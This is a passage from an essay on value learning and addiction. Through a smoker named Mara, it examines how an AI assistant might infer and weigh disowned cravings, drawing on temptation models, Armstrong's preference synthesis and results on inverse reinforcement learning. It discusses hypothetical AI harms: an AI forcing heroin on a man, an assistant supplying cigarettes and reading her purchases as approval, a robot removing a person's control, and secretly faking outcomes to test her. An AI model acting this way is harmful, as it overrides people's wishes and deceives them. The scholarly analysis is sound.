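The philosopher Alejandro Pérez Carballo objected in 2018 that this can't be the right description of an unwilling addict. He argued that, on plausible assumptions, a minimally rational person must prefer the preferences she actually has. One way to reach that conclusion is as follows:

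1. Mara ranks smoking tonight above abstaining, after counting everything that matters to her.
2. She judges a preference only by what it would lead her to do.
3. A preference for smoking would lead her to smoke, and a preference for abstaining would lead her to abstain.
4. So she must rank her preference for smoking above a preference for abstaining.

If this is right, anyone who fits Jeffrey's description is confused, whereas Frankfurt's unwilling addict seems to be in trouble but perfectly clear-headed.

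The second step is the easiest to deny, because Mara may care about what she prefers as well as what she does. Suppose abstaining is worth 3 to her if she does it reluctantly and 6 if she does it because she prefers to. Smoking is worth 5. Tonight she can only abstain reluctantly, so she prefers to smoke. But she would rather be someone who preferred abstaining, since abstaining would then be worth 6. She can hold both preferences without contradicting herself.

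*A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* (Ji 2025) builds a formal theory around this sort of value. A person likes a preference if she prefers behaving as if she held it, so it matters to her that she gives something up willingly. The later version, *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices* (Ji 2026), opens with a husband asking his wife why she didn't just tell him to do the dishes. She answers that he should want to do them.

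Someone could also deny the third step, because a preference can change how an outcome feels. Without the craving, Mara would find it painless to abstain, so she might rank painless abstinence above smoking, and smoking above a miserable evening without cigarettes. That ranking is rational, but it doesn't show that she disowns the craving. A smoker who would take a painless cure, but otherwise has no complaint about his craving, ranks the three outcomes the same way.

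Someone could also reject the first step and say that the craving moves Mara even though she doesn't rank smoking higher. Watson would probably prefer this reply. But then she has an ordinary preference for abstaining and a craving that defeats it, and we don't need to mention preferences about preferences.

Under Jeffrey's model, if the assistant leaves cigarettes off the order, Mara abstains reluctantly, which is worth 3 to her, while smoking is worth 5. Her wish for other preferences is a reason to help her change them, perhaps by ordering tablets that weaken the craving, but not to withhold cigarettes tonight, while her preferences are unchanged.

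### A craving as a cost

*Harmful Addiction* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) models a person's welfare as depending on the options she has as well as the one she picks. Each option has a commitment utility, which is what it would be worth to her if it were her only option, and a temptation utility, which measures how strongly it tempts her when it is available. Her welfare on a single evening is the commitment utility of the option she picks, minus the disutility of self-control. That disutility is the temptation utility of the most tempting option available minus that of the option she picks.

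Suppose abstaining has a commitment utility of 3 and a temptation utility of 0, while smoking has a commitment utility of 0 and a temptation utility of 5. If there are cigarettes in the house and Mara resists them, her welfare is 3 − 5 = −2. If she smokes, there is nothing to resist, and her welfare is 0. So she smokes. If no cigarettes are available, her welfare is 3.

The craving never adds to the total. When Mara smokes, she avoids the effort of resisting but doesn't gain 5 units of something good. If the craving doubled to 10, smoking would still leave her at 0. Her craving would give an assistant that used this model no reason to supply cigarettes, but a good reason to keep them out of the house.

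It might have that reason even if she never smoked them. If the temptation were only 2, Mara would resist and end the evening with 3 − 2 = 1, but without cigarettes in the house she would have 3. In the present-bias model, removing an option helps only if it changes what someone does, but Gul and Pesendorfer think people also value not having to resist temptation.

The full model follows a person through time:

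W(d_(t−1)) = max [u(c, d) + σ(d_(t−1))v(d) + δW(d)] − max [σ(d_(t−1))v(d̂)]

W is her welfare from period t onwards, d is how much of the drug she takes, and c is everything else she consumes. Both maximums range over what she can afford in that period, and d̂ is the most tempting amount of the drug she could take. Commitment utility is u + δW, where δ is the weight on the future. Temptation utility is σv. Addiction enters the model through the multiplier σ, which depends on d_(t−1), the amount she took in the previous period. For an addictive drug, σ rises with past use, so a heavy week makes the next week's temptation stronger without changing what she would choose if she could commit in advance. Gul and Pesendorfer call consumption compulsive when it differs from that advance choice.

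In this model, a tax can stop Mara smoking and still leave her worse off. Suppose it takes 2.5 off the value of smoking. Smoking is now worth −2.5 to her and resisting is still worth −2, so she abstains and ends up with −2, whereas before the tax she smoked and had 0. Taxes also hurt some smokers in Bernheim and Rangel's model, but that is because people in the hot mode ignore the price. Mara responds to the price, and she is worse off because cigarettes are still on sale and resisting them takes self-control. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a ban can raise welfare where a tax lowers it, because a ban removes the temptation. Their proof covers an addictive drug that people would not use at all if they could commit.

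As evidence, Gul and Pesendorfer cite a poll taken in Connecticut in February 2002, in which 66 per cent of smokers opposed a 61-cent rise in the cigarette tax and 32 per cent supported it. The smokers in Gruber and Köszegi's model should want a tax of at least a dollar a pack. But smokers who don't know that they are present-biased would oppose the rise too, so the poll is weak evidence. Gul and Pesendorfer also question the finding that cigarette taxes make smokers happier. They argue that if a government forced everyone to have a painful operation with a small benefit, a later survey would find people happier because the pain would be over. This is a fair point about smokers who quit, since the worst of their withdrawal is over, but it is weaker for those who still pay the tax every day.

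Gul and Pesendorfer say their standard of welfare "refuses to second-guess the decisions of individuals". If Mara would choose in the morning to have no cigarettes that evening, she is better off without them. If the cigarettes are there anyway and she smokes, smoking was the better choice available. They illustrate the first claim with a man who throws out his last packet, visits a friend the next day, and accepts a cigarette. The friend's spouse objects that he was trying to quit. The friend replies that yesterday's self wanted to quit, and today's self was nice enough to visit. Gul and Pesendorfer think this is a poor excuse. An assistant would be making much the same excuse if it added cigarettes to Mara's basket and then pointed out that she had tapped on them at nine in the evening.

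For a value learner, the model has two weaknesses. It assumes that temptation disappears along with the option, but a smoker in withdrawal can feel wretched in a house with no cigarettes. It also leaves out why someone commits, though Mara might do so only to protect her lungs. Pierpont, the preacher who fought his desire for men, might have committed to never meeting a man, and the model would then treat his desire only as something that makes him worse off.

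### Letting one preference reweight another

In 2019, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a method that gives disowning a separate role. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) presents it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inferring about what a person wants, but people have to build in the right assumptions.

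Armstrong's basic unit is the partial preference, a comparison that a person makes in her mind between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Each comparison gets a weight that reflects how strongly she feels about it. The system groups similar comparisons, extends them to new situations and puts them on a common scale. It then adds them up, so conflicting preferences usually end in a compromise.

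The system combines preferences about preferences first, then uses the result to raise or lower the weights of the preferences they are about. Mara's rejection of her craving would therefore change how much the craving counts in the sum, rather than being added as one more desire.

A higher preference doesn't automatically override a lower one. In one of Armstrong's examples, a vague wish to meet some formal standard of behaviour need not overrule a strong love for a particular person. If Mara only mildly wishes she were less drawn to cigarettes, the system might reduce the weight of her craving from 5 to 4.5, leaving the ranking of her preferences unchanged. A settled rejection might reduce it to 1. This seems much more sensible than letting any second-order desire, however faint, override any first-order one. It also gives some protection to a person like Emily, the doctoral student, if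 her disapproval of her urge to leave is weaker than the urge.

The method aims to capture a person's preferences around a given time, and Armstrong admits that it is hard to say how long that period should be. A short window gives passing urges too much influence, while a long one leaves time for the person's preferences to drift or for someone to manipulate them. A ten-minute window at nine in the evening would mostly contain Mara's craving, while a year-long one might include two serious attempts to quit and a summer when she was happy to smoke.

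Charlie Steiner, who also works on value learning, argued in reply that a person's preferences exist only in some model of the person, since the person herself is a cluster of atoms that no one would describe as an idealised agent. In his view, once the developers have chosen a model and a procedure, there are no separate "actual preferences" for the AI to check its answer against. Armstrong agreed, and said this was one reason he writes of synthesising preferences rather than learning them.

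So if one procedure multiplies Mara's craving by 0.4 and another multiplies it by 0.7, no measurement of Mara will show which is correct. Some procedures would still be worse than others because they would get facts about her wrong, such as whether a cigarette calms her. Armstrong also thinks that even a rough synthesis would exclude outcomes a person would obviously reject, like an AI that ended all human contact because contact is sometimes painful. But that test wouldn't help choose between 0.4 and 0.7, because they are too close together.

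Steiner suggested that an AI should try to model people as they want to be modelled, which gives Mara a say in the choice of procedure. Armstrong's method does too, because it takes account of preferences about the synthesis itself. For example, someone with a taste for philosophy might want her higher-order preferences to count for more. In a follow-up post, *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”*, Steiner doubts that an AI should rely on this, because people often say things about how to combine their preferences that would be disastrous to follow. After a bad night, Mara might tell the assistant never to let her have nicotine in any form again. If it obeyed, it would have to refuse her the patches that could help her quit.

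### How far does the weight have to fall?

Suppose the assistant multiplies Mara's craving by a factor w, where 1 is full weight and 0 excludes the craving. The assistant will leave cigarettes off the order if 5w is less than 3, so w has to be below 0.6.

But she may not disown all of the pull to smoke. Suppose 1.5 of the 5 is relief from withdrawal, which she wants regardless of what she thinks of the craving. If the relief keeps its full weight, w applies only to the other 3.5. The assistant then leaves cigarettes off the order if 1.5 + 3.5w is less than 3, so w must be below about 0.43. The table shows the effect of different factors.

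| Weight on the craving | Case for cigarettes, if the whole pull is down-weighted | Case for cigarettes, if relief keeps full weight | Case for quitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.25 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |

An assistant unsure whether a disowned craving counts could compromise by giving it half weight. In Mara's case, this ranks not smoking above smoking only if the assistant also discounts the relief she gets from smoking. Offering another product could matter more than choosing the exact weight. If a nicotine patch gives her the same relief, she gets that 1.5 whether she smokes or not. Not smoking then ranks higher as long as 3.5w is less than 3, which is true for any weight w below about 0.86.

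The simplest rule is to reduce the weight of every disowned craving by the same factor. This is easy to state and check, but it depends heavily on a yes-or-no judgement about whether the person disowns the craving, when they may be ambivalent.

A graded factor can vary with how much Mara objects to each craving. If it is 0.9 on the balcony with her friend and 0.2 outside the tobacco shop, and relief keeps its full weight, the case for cigarettes is 4.65 on the balcony and 2.2 outside the shop. The assistant could use the same method when it isn't sure that she disowns a craving. Suppose it would use a factor of 0.2 if it were certain, but is only 70 per cent confident. The average factor is then 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.44, which brings the case for cigarettes to 3.04, just enough for the assistant to order them. At 75 per cent confidence the case is 2.9, and the assistant leaves them out.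 I doubt that anyone could measure Mara's attitude finely enough to justify a decision that depends on so small a difference, so it would be better to ask her when the totals are this close.

Excluding the craving avoids false precision about the factor, but it makes the craving's strength irrelevant. If none of the pull were relief, a pull to quit of 0.1 would outweigh a craving of 50. Gul and Pesendorfer's model also gives no value to satisfying the temptation in itself, but it counts the craving's strength against resisting it. If cigarettes are already on the table, their model implies that Mara does better to smoke (0) than to resist (−2), while exclusion implies that she should abstain. If the assistant is still deciding what to buy, both imply that it should leave cigarettes out.

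All these calculations take the 5 and the 3 as given, but choices alone wouldn't supply those numbers. Under the usual formula for noisy choice, a gap of 2 means that Mara smokes on about 88 per cent of such evenings. Pulls of 12 and 10 have the same gap and so predict the same behaviour, but any factor below about 0.83 would reverse their order. With pulls of 2.5 and 0.5, the factor would have to be below 0.2. Applying a multiplier therefore requires the size of each pull, measured from a meaningful zero, and a reward model fitted to her choices learns only the gap.

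There may also be no single scale on which to measure them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that one number per outcome can fail to represent even one person's values, because people don't always have a rate at which they would trade one value for another. They think reward learning suits only narrow tasks where people are willing to make such trades, and they point to alternatives that keep several quantities separate. An assistant built this way could score each option separately on Mara's craving, her need for relief and her wish to quit. If no option was best on all three, someone would still have to choose among them.

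### Counting the same objection twice

A developer can easily misuse a multiplier by lowering it for a reason the sum already includes. Suppose Mara's craving has a strength of 5 and her pull to quit has a strength of 3, all of it from fear for her lungs. If the developer gives cravings for harmful things half weight, the assistant compares 2.5 with 3 and leaves cigarettes out of the order. But this counts the harm twice, once as her reason to quit and again as the reason to take 2.5 off the craving, so a harm that Mara weighs at 3 has the effect of one worth 5.5. If the assistant counts the harm once, it compares 5 with 3 and orders cigarettes.

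The developer might reply that Mara underrates the damage to her lungs. She may well, but then the developer should correct the 3 for harm. If Mara is present-biased with a β of 0.7, the full harm is 3 / 0.7, or about 4.3. This is still less than 5, so the assistant would need another reason to leave cigarettes off the order.

Mara's disowning of the craving can also be counted twice. Suppose 2 units of her pull to quit come from fear for her lungs, and 1 comes from her dislike of being moved by the craving. If the assistant uses that dislike to lower the factor, it should remove that 1 unit from the case for quitting. The factor must then be below 0.4 to change the order, or below about 0.14 if relief keeps its full weight. Armstrong's method avoids this double counting in principle, because preferences about preferences change the weights of lower-level preferences and are not added to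 their sum. In practice, the system would have to tell the two kinds of preference apart, and when Mara says "I hate needing these", she may be thinking of her lungs, the craving, or both.

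## Can consumption alone show that a craving is disowned?

A developer can't apply any of these weights until the assistant can identify which cravings Mara disowns. Her purchases are the easiest evidence to use, because the assistant already has the records and doesn't need to ask her anything. Frankfurt's three addicts all take the drug every time, which suggests that purchases won't be enough. But real people sometimes resist, more at some times and places than at others, and a good enough program might find signs of conflict in that pattern.

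### Inferring a preference from a detour

Evans and colleagues built a program of this kind. It estimates what an imaginary person likes, and whether temptation affects her, from the paths she takes through a small grid of streets to get lunch. The grid contains a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop.

The program assumes that the person usually takes the best step but sometimes slips. She takes step a with probability proportional to e^(α·EU(a)), where EU(a) is the utility she expects from it. If α is 0, she walks at random, and the larger α is, the more reliably she chooses the best step. She also discounts hyperbolically, so a meal n steps away counts for 1/(1 + kn) of its full value. Like present bias, this can make her abandon a plan as a temptation gets closer.

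Suppose, for illustration, that k is 1, lunch at the cafe is worth 10 and a doughnut is worth 5. One doughnut shop is 5 steps away and the other is 6. The cafe is 9 steps away by a direct route that passes the farther doughnut shop, or 10 by a detour that avoids it. At the start, the cafe looks better, because it counts as 10/10 = 1 and the nearer doughnut shop counts as 5/6, or about 0.83. But one step from the farther doughnut shop, the doughnut looks better, because it counts as 5/2 = 2.5 and the cafe, still 4 steps away, counts as 10/5 = 2.

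Alice, a naive agent, doesn't foresee this change. She sets off for the cafe by the direct route and ends up eating a doughnut. Beth has the same preferences but is sophisticated, so she knows the direct route would end at the doughnut shop. From where she starts, she values that outcome at only 5/7 (about 0.71) and reaching the cafe by the detour at 10/11 (about 0.91), so she takes the detour.

The program tests many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise against Alice's path, and raises the probability of those that predict it well. A simple love of doughnuts doesn't explain the path, because she could have gone to the nearer shop. Either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, and the other numbers in the illustration stay the same, the cafe must be worth more than about 8.3 to her, or she would have gone straight to the nearer doughnut shop, and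 less than 12.5, or she would have resisted the doughnuts.

In the most striking case, the person eats doughnuts at two of three lunches and takes the detour to the cafe once. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe. A program that ignored time inconsistency would infer that she prefers doughnuts and treat the trip to the cafe as noise.

Evans and colleagues also asked people to explain the paths. In the first experiment, 120 judges had already seen two lunches that suggested a preference for the cafe. They found temptation the most plausible explanation, thinking that Alice had given in to it and Beth had avoided it. Other judges, who had not seen the earlier lunches, wrote their own explanations. They more often suggested that the person had a false belief, such as not knowing about the nearer doughnut shop, or simply liked one shop better. In a third experiment,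 50 judges saw the three lunches, and 54 per cent thought the person preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 points, so this could be an even split. The experiments therefore support the conclusion that eating doughnuts more often need not mean preferring them, but neither the judges' answers nor the program's results strongly suggest a preference for the cafe.

The detour also provided much of the evidence. A record of purchases would show only a doughnut, a cafe lunch and another doughnut. Similarly, Mara's receipts wouldn't show that she walks round the block to avoid the tobacco shop.

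Even if the assistant knew Beth's route, it would learn which outcomes she prefers, not whether she disowns a craving. The program has no variable for what a person thinks of her own desires. Beth might be fond of her sweet tooth and be avoiding doughnuts only until a wedding.

### Why any behaviour fits any preference

The program could infer preferences only because its designers had limited the ways the person could go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study what happens without such limits. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all her biases. Her policy, π, is what she does in every possible situation. A planner and reward function together explain her behaviour if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer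 knows π perfectly, so more data could not help.

They first show that every reward function is compatible with every policy. They prove this by pairing an arbitrary reward function with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. Mara could love cigarettes, hate them or care only about stamps, and with a suitable planner, each of these preferences would lead to exactly the smoking the assistant observes.

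Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then identify three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- Mara wants nothing, and her planner just produces her behaviour.
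- Mara wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and she always picks what she wants most at that moment.
- Mara hates whatever she does at each moment, and she always picks what she hates most.

The proof starts from the simplest explanation that fits her behaviour, whatever that is. It takes only a short extra instruction to apply that explanation's planner to its reward, which gives π. A few more short instructions then turn π into any of the absurd explanations. The absurd explanations therefore can't be much longer than the simplest one, so a preference for simplicity can't exclude them.

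A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects the person. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this requires judgements that her policy does not contain. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A full explanation would have to account for why this effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim that a sensible explanation is longer as a conjecture, supported by the long history of failed attempts to find a simple rule for separating people's goals from their mistakes.

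Simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite, because the opposite needs only two extra minus signs. Let −p be the planner that reverses a reward before using it, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. If Mara's behaviour fits the story that she values her health but often gives in to cravings, it fits equally well with a story in which she wants the opposite and her planner reverses it back.

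The result depends somewhat on the programming language, because someone could design a language that expressed the sensible explanation in a single character. But they would have to know that explanation already. Armstrong and Mindermann assume only that the language can express basic operations, such as reversing a sign, in a few instructions.

Nobody would believe that Mara hates everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge each other's irrationality and often agree, so people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simple explanations, that they did not learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions". The theorem shows that a developer has to supply some, but good ones may still be easy to find.

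### What stays hidden when people are impatient

Suppose the developer assumes that Mara chooses noisily and discounts hyperbolically, as in the lunch experiments. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that even then, her choices alone may not be enough to determine her preferences.

Skalse and Abate illustrate hyperbolic discounting with a gym example. Buying a membership has a value of −1, exercising has a value of −16, and the benefit, which comes one step after the exercise, has a value of 30. A reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its value. Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. A naive person buys the membership and then goes home, while a sophisticated person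 never buys it. A "resolute" person sticks to the original plan and exercises.

They prove that, with unlimited data about a naive or sophisticated person, an observer who knows how she discounts can learn how much better each option looks to her than the alternatives in the same situation. But the observer can't infer a single set of rewards from these comparisons. For example, a second naive person might enjoy buying memberships (+1), dislike exercise (−1) and get no later benefit from it. Buying looks 1 unit better to her than not buying, and exercising looks 1 unit worse than going home. Both differences are the same for the first person, so the two behave identically, including how often they slip.

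The difference matters when someone tries to correct for impatience. Without discounting, the first person would gain 14 units from exercising, while the second would lose 1. Skalse and Abate prove that, in nearly any environment, observing a person who discounts in one way doesn't determine her rewards precisely enough to predict what she would do if she discounted differently. A value learner would have to make such a prediction to infer what Mara would choose without present bias.

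In the earlier present-bias example, a cigarette gave Mara 10 units of pleasure and did 12 units of later harm, which she counted as 8.4. The cigarette therefore looked 1.6 units better to her than abstaining, as would a harmless cigarette that gave her 1.6 units of pleasure. The assistant can learn from medical evidence that real cigarettes are harmful, but it can't determine from that evidence or from her purchases how much Mara minds the harm.

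The strength of a person's present bias is also hard to infer. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) proves that for any combination of present bias (β) and ordinary discounting (δ), some set of utilities fits a person's choices exactly. An economist can narrow the possibilities by comparing choices in situations that differ in their future consequences but not in their immediate payoffs. For example, the economist might compare smoking before and after an announcement that cigarettes will cost more next year. However, the paper finds that such comparisons usually give a good estimate only of β multiplied by δ. A person with a β of 0.7 and a δ of 0.9 can look much like someone with a β of 0.9 and a δ of 0.7, although only the first has a strong present bias.

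Delay is not good evidence of present bias either. Suppose a surgeon tells Mara to stop smoking within a month, and she stops on the last day. She may have procrastinated, or she may have sensibly waited for a day when quitting would be easier. In *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2019) study tasks whose costs and benefits vary from day to day. They show that if people become more likely to act as a deadline approaches, their timing fits any degree of present bias, provided they are fully naive or fully sophisticated about their bias. In one of their examples, an analyst who wrongly guesses how costs vary estimates a β between 0.561 and 0.819 for someone with no present bias.

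Some economists do test for present bias with consumption data alone. Piccoli and Tiezzi (2023), in *Eggs When Young, Chicken When Old*, used repeated surveys of Russian smokers and rejected present bias for both young and adult smokers, though the young discounted the future much more heavily. Their test extends Becker and Murphy's model. Their earlier article, *Rational addiction and time-consistency* (2021), explains that in this kind of model consistent and naive smokers have demand equations of the same form, but the estimates can distinguish them. Rejecting present bias therefore depends on the model's assumptions about what people get from smoking. The theorem of Abbring and colleagues implies that, without such assumptions, some set of utilities would make the same purchases consistent with present bias.

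Results are more hopeful for people who plan well. *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making* (Cao, Wu and Xu, 2024) gives conditions under which an automated investment adviser could recover a client's utilities and a general pattern of discounting from what she does with her money. The paper assumes that the client follows the best plan for her preferences. That is a reasonable starting point for an investor, but we can't assume it about Mara.

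### When better prediction makes things worse

A system that makes the wrong assumption may do more harm as it learns more. In Armstrong's example, an AI must either force heroin on a man or leave him alone. If it forces the drug on him, he will desperately seek more. Otherwise, he will mildly avoid heroin.

At first, the AI doesn't know how he will react, but it has a vague idea that people think heroin is bad. It gives a probability of 45 per cent to a strong dislike of heroin, in which case forcing the drug on him scores −2 and leaving him alone scores +2. It gives another 45 per cent to a mild dislike, with scores of −1 and +1. The remaining 10 per cent covers every other preference. Even if all of that 10 per cent were a strong liking for heroin, the expected score for forcing it on him would be

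0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15

The score for leaving him alone would be 1.15, so the ignorant AI leaves him alone.

Now suppose the AI learns to predict his behaviour perfectly before it acts, but still assumes that he is rational. A simple dislike of heroin can't explain why he would desperately seek it after a forced dose. The only preference that fits is a compound one, in which he strongly wants heroin if the AI has forced it on him and mildly wants to avoid it if the AI hasn't. The AI therefore forces it on him, because that would satisfy the strong preference and score 2, while leaving him alone would satisfy the mild one and score 1.

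More observation wouldn't correct this mistake, because a complicated enough preference can make any behaviour rational. The AI would need to assume instead that a forced dose makes people seek heroin whatever they wanted before. His desperate seeking would then be no evidence of what he wants, and only his mild avoidance would count. Mild dislike had a prior probability of 45 per cent, and the other preferences that still fit had at most 10 per cent combined, so the probability of mild dislike would rise to at least 0.45/0.55, or about 82 per cent. Forcing the drug on him would score at most −0.45, compared with 1 for leaving him alone.

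Readers objected that the man need not be irrational. One imagined a drug whose only effect is to cure its own terrible withdrawal symptoms, so that people have no reason to start taking it but a good reason to continue once they have. The reply was that "heroin replaces what he wants" and "he wants heroin only once he has had it" predict the same behaviour, so an observer needs some prior view about what counts as irrational. The discussion also included a harmless case, in which an AI gives someone a sock and he then wants another. It has the same structure as the heroin case, so the formal model can't be used to distinguish the two.

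I think the objection is right about addicts but doesn't justify what the AI does. Someone who rationally takes the withdrawal drug is still worse off than if he had never started. Another critic pointed out a related error in the AI's reasoning. Desperate seeking shows only that there is a large gap in value between having the drug and going without it. If having it is worth 2 and going without is worth −2, the gap is 4. The gap is also 4 if having it is worth −1 and going without is worth −5, but then forcing the drug on him scores −1. Armstrong accepted that the AI would need to put such preferences on a common scale before comparing them.

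Skalse and Abate found the same gap in the gym example, since choices show which option looks better in a situation but not how good it is to be in that situation. This gap also explains what goes wrong in Parfit's story of the addictive injections. An assistant would make a similar mistake if it kept Mara well supplied with cigarettes, saw her buy more and concluded that it was serving her well.

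### Adding assumptions about error

A developer can add an assumption about how people make mistakes, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows how much this can help. It considers a person who is still learning what she likes and whose average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero. In general, her choices reveal only her favourite option in each situation. But if her mistakes follow the usual formula for noisy choice, in which worse mistakes are rarer, an observer can estimate the whole reward function, with accuracy that depends on how often she meets each situation. People are unlikely to fit the formula exactly, since they would have to know the precise value of every option to make mistakes in the right proportions.

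Like Evans and colleagues, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences and mistakes together, but from the moves of language models in repeated games. It allows for more kinds of mistake, including looking only one step ahead, repeating earlier moves and occasional lapses. Such a method could suit a smoker who lights up partly out of habit, although success with language models wouldn't show that it works on people.

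Another approach is to trust some choices less than others. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts the formula that reward models use to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. If one answer scores d higher than the other, the probability that the person prefers it becomes 1 / (1 + e^(−bd)), where b measures how reliably people choose the better answer. The proposed method lowers b wherever a bias probably distorts people's judgement.

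Suppose Mara chooses between directions to a tobacco shop and advice to wait for the urge to pass. In the evening she picks the directions nine times in ten, and in the morning she picks the advice nine times in ten. If there are equally many evening and morning choices and b is 1 for both, the two answers get equal scores. If the developer lowers b to 0.5 for the evening choices, the advice scores about 0.7 points higher than the directions. But if the assistant had only the evening choices, lowering b would favor the directions, which would have to score 4.4 points higher than the advice, rather than 2.2, to explain why she still picked them nine times in ten.

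Lowering b for evening choices also assumes that Mara's judgement is worse in the evening. That may be true of her smoking, but applying the same rule to the man who plans to work late and goes out with friends instead would favour his plan to work over his choice to go out. Armstrong and Mindermann see a further danger in systems that identify people's mistakes. In their framework, a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person. They note that their framework does not yet represent self-determination, so it can't count this loss of control as a harm.

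### Adding evidence beyond consumption

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) model a user who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from how well each turns out, but may misperceive the results. Suppose 40 per cent of Mara's cigarettes really satisfy her, but she remembers half of the disappointing ones as satisfying too. She will behave exactly like an unbiased smoker who finds 70 per cent satisfying, because 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Biechy and colleagues prove that nobody can distinguish such users by their choices alone, however long they watch. In simulations, their classifiers did no better than chance. Besides watching, the assistant could also run a test.

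Tests can reveal a different bias, in which people dismiss bad results more readily the more they expect good ones. If the observer makes an option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user soon gives it up, while a biased one keeps choosing it. In the simulations, the choices of the two kinds of user were 90 per cent separated after 16 rounds when the observer could force the user to keep trying the option, and after 27 when the observer had to wait for the user to choose it. The test may not work for a bias that stays the same whatever the person expects, and nobody has yet shown whether passive observation could reveal the bias that depends on expectations.

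The test resembles experiments in which researchers spoil a rat's reward to see whether it keeps pressing the lever. A version for Mara might involve secretly replacing her cigarettes with nicotine-free ones. Biechy and colleagues say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited, and that even 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real users. If Mara kept smoking the nicotine-free cigarettes, the assistant might learn that she smokes out of habit or overestimates the pleasure, but she could do either without disowning the craving.

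Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can help show what she wants when her choices don't. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a strong hand who decides to stay in the game against a very confident opponent. She may want to win and be relying on her cards. Or she may find her opponent attractive, judge from his confidence that he has the better hand, and want to flatter him by losing. Someone who could inspect her reasoning could tell which motive she had, provided they knew what the parts of that reasoning meant. Brain research might offer a little of this kind of evidence for addiction, and Bernheim and Rangel rely on it to argue that some drug use is a mistake.

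How people try to influence their future choices can also be evidence. Abbring and colleagues suggest that willingness to restrict one's own options may reveal present bias better than ordinary choices do. *Estimating Biases in Smoking Cessation* measured smokers' biases from how much they would pay for future rewards for abstaining.

Mara could tell the assistant that she wishes the craving didn't move her to act. Unlike her receipts, that statement is about the craving itself. But her words are behaviour too, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to them, and the assistant would have to assume that she usually means what she says. That assumption can be wrong, for example when she wants to please whoever is asking.

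## What do quit attempts and commitment devices reveal?

Mara can also act on her wish not to smoke. She might throw out her cigarettes, or tell the assistant on Monday to refuse any order for them until Sunday. She gives something up by doing this, which makes these acts more convincing than words alone. Unlike her purchases, they are also meant to limit her later choices.

Many smokers try to quit, but few succeed. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) cites American figures from 1993–94, when 46 per cent of smokers made a serious attempt to quit but only 5.7 per cent went a month or more without smoking. The share who had tried to quit in the previous year was almost the same in the paper's own sample of 2,000 smokers in the Philippines. An attempt shows that Mara wanted to quit enough to put up with some withdrawal. But repeated failures also fit Becker and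 Murphy's model, so they don't show that she is acting against her own plans.

### Paying to lose an option

A commitment device restricts or penalises a person's own later choices. A present-biased person who knows her own bias has reason to want one, but a consistent planner does not. In the earlier example, where Mara's β was 0.7, she planned to abstain but smoked when the time came, because she then counted the 12 units of harm as only 8.4, less than the 10 units of pleasure. The day before, that cigarette is worth 0.7 × (10 − 12) = −1.4 to her, so she would give up as much as 1.4 units to make cigarettes unavailable. A consistent planner would give up nothing, because she expects to abstain anyway. If the pleasure were 13, the consistent planner would expect to smoke and approve of it, so she would still give up nothing.

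A payment like this also comes closer to disowning the craving than a plan does. Mara can plan to abstain without thinking about the craving, but when she pays for a restriction, she usually expects that she would otherwise act on the craving and is trying to prevent that. She may instead expect to resist and want to be spared the effort. The payment doesn't show why she wants to abstain, though, and she may only be protecting her lungs.

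### Smokers, drinkers and phone users

Giné and colleagues tested a commitment device for smokers with a bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. Bank staff approached smokers in the street and offered some of them, chosen at random, an account called CARES. A smoker opened it with at least 50 pesos, about a dollar, and for six months could add money but not withdraw it. He then took a urine test for nicotine. If he passed, he got his money back without interest; otherwise the bank gave it to charity. Of the 781 smokers who received the offer, 83 signed up, or 11 per cent. Their balances grew to about 550 pesos on average, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in six months. Two-thirds failed the test and lost the money.

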